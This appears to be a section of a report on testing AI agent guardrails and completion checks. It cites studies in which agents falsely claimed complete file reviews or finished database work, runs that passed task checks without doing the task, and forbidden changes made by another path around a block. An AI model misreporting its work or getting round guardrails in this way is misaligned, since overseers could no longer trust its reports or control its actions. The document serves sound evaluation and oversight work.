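Better tests help only in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25. Keeping some tests hidden from the agent is safer, although repeated feedback from them would gradually reveal what they check.

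A completion check is weaker still if it relies on the agent's own report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review every file in a set. The files were short enough for each model to read in full, and a file counted as read if the agent had read one distinctive line of it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

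Passing tests can make such a report look more credible than it should. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. But for some tables, its code stopped before ensuring they had their indexes. Overstated success accounted for 235 (69.3%) of the false claims in that study.

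These reviews show that an agent's claim that it has finished is poor evidence that it has. They don't show that a completion check causes false reports, because no guardrail had blocked anything. To verify completion, the harness can compare a file review's report with its log of the files the agent opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, or look up the flight agent's reservation.

### A test for shifted errors

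A team can test whether a guardrail prevents errors or moves them by running the same tasks with and without it and following each blocked action to the end of its run. Ahad and colleagues did this with AttriGuard on 14 tasks. In the hardest condition, where outside text contradicted the user's request, they ran each task five times with AttriGuard and five times without. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. Runs that ended with the outcome the user had authorised rose from 38 to 47, an increase that could be due to chance.

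AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and in all nine cases the agent failed to achieve the authorised result. Agents seem to recover much better from correct blocks than from mistaken ones, but these are small numbers from a few tasks, so the true shares could be quite different.

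An ordinary task score would have hidden some of this. In 13 of the study's 420 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's task check although it had not achieved what the user authorised. For the flight agent, the test should therefore sort runs by what actually happened after a block:

| How the run ended | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent handled the request correctly | The reservation and the reply |
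| The agent dropped legitimate work | The request, compared with the reservation |
| The forbidden change happened by another path | The database and a kernel or network log |
| The agent gave a harmful or false reply | The reply, compared with the log of tool calls |
| The agent passed a check but did not do the task | Tests that the agent never saw |

The two versions of a run should be identical until the first block. Otherwise, random differences could be mistaken for effects of the guardrail. On DTap, Sankar and colleagues started both versions from the same saved state and removed the randomness from the models' output. The transcripts then matched exactly up to the first blocked call in 82.8% of the pairs they compared. When a simulated customer makes identical starts impossible, the team can repeat each task many times and compare averages.

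The runs without the guardrail also show which failures would have happened anyway. Suppose the airline tests 200 requests. Without the gate, 30 runs end in a forbidden cancellation and 10 leave legitimate work unfinished. With the gate, none end in a forbidden cancellation, but 22 leave legitimate work unfinished and 5 give the customer a false confirmation. The gate has prevented 30 errors and added 17. If most of the unfinished requests follow the same block message, the airline can rewrite that message and rerun the test.
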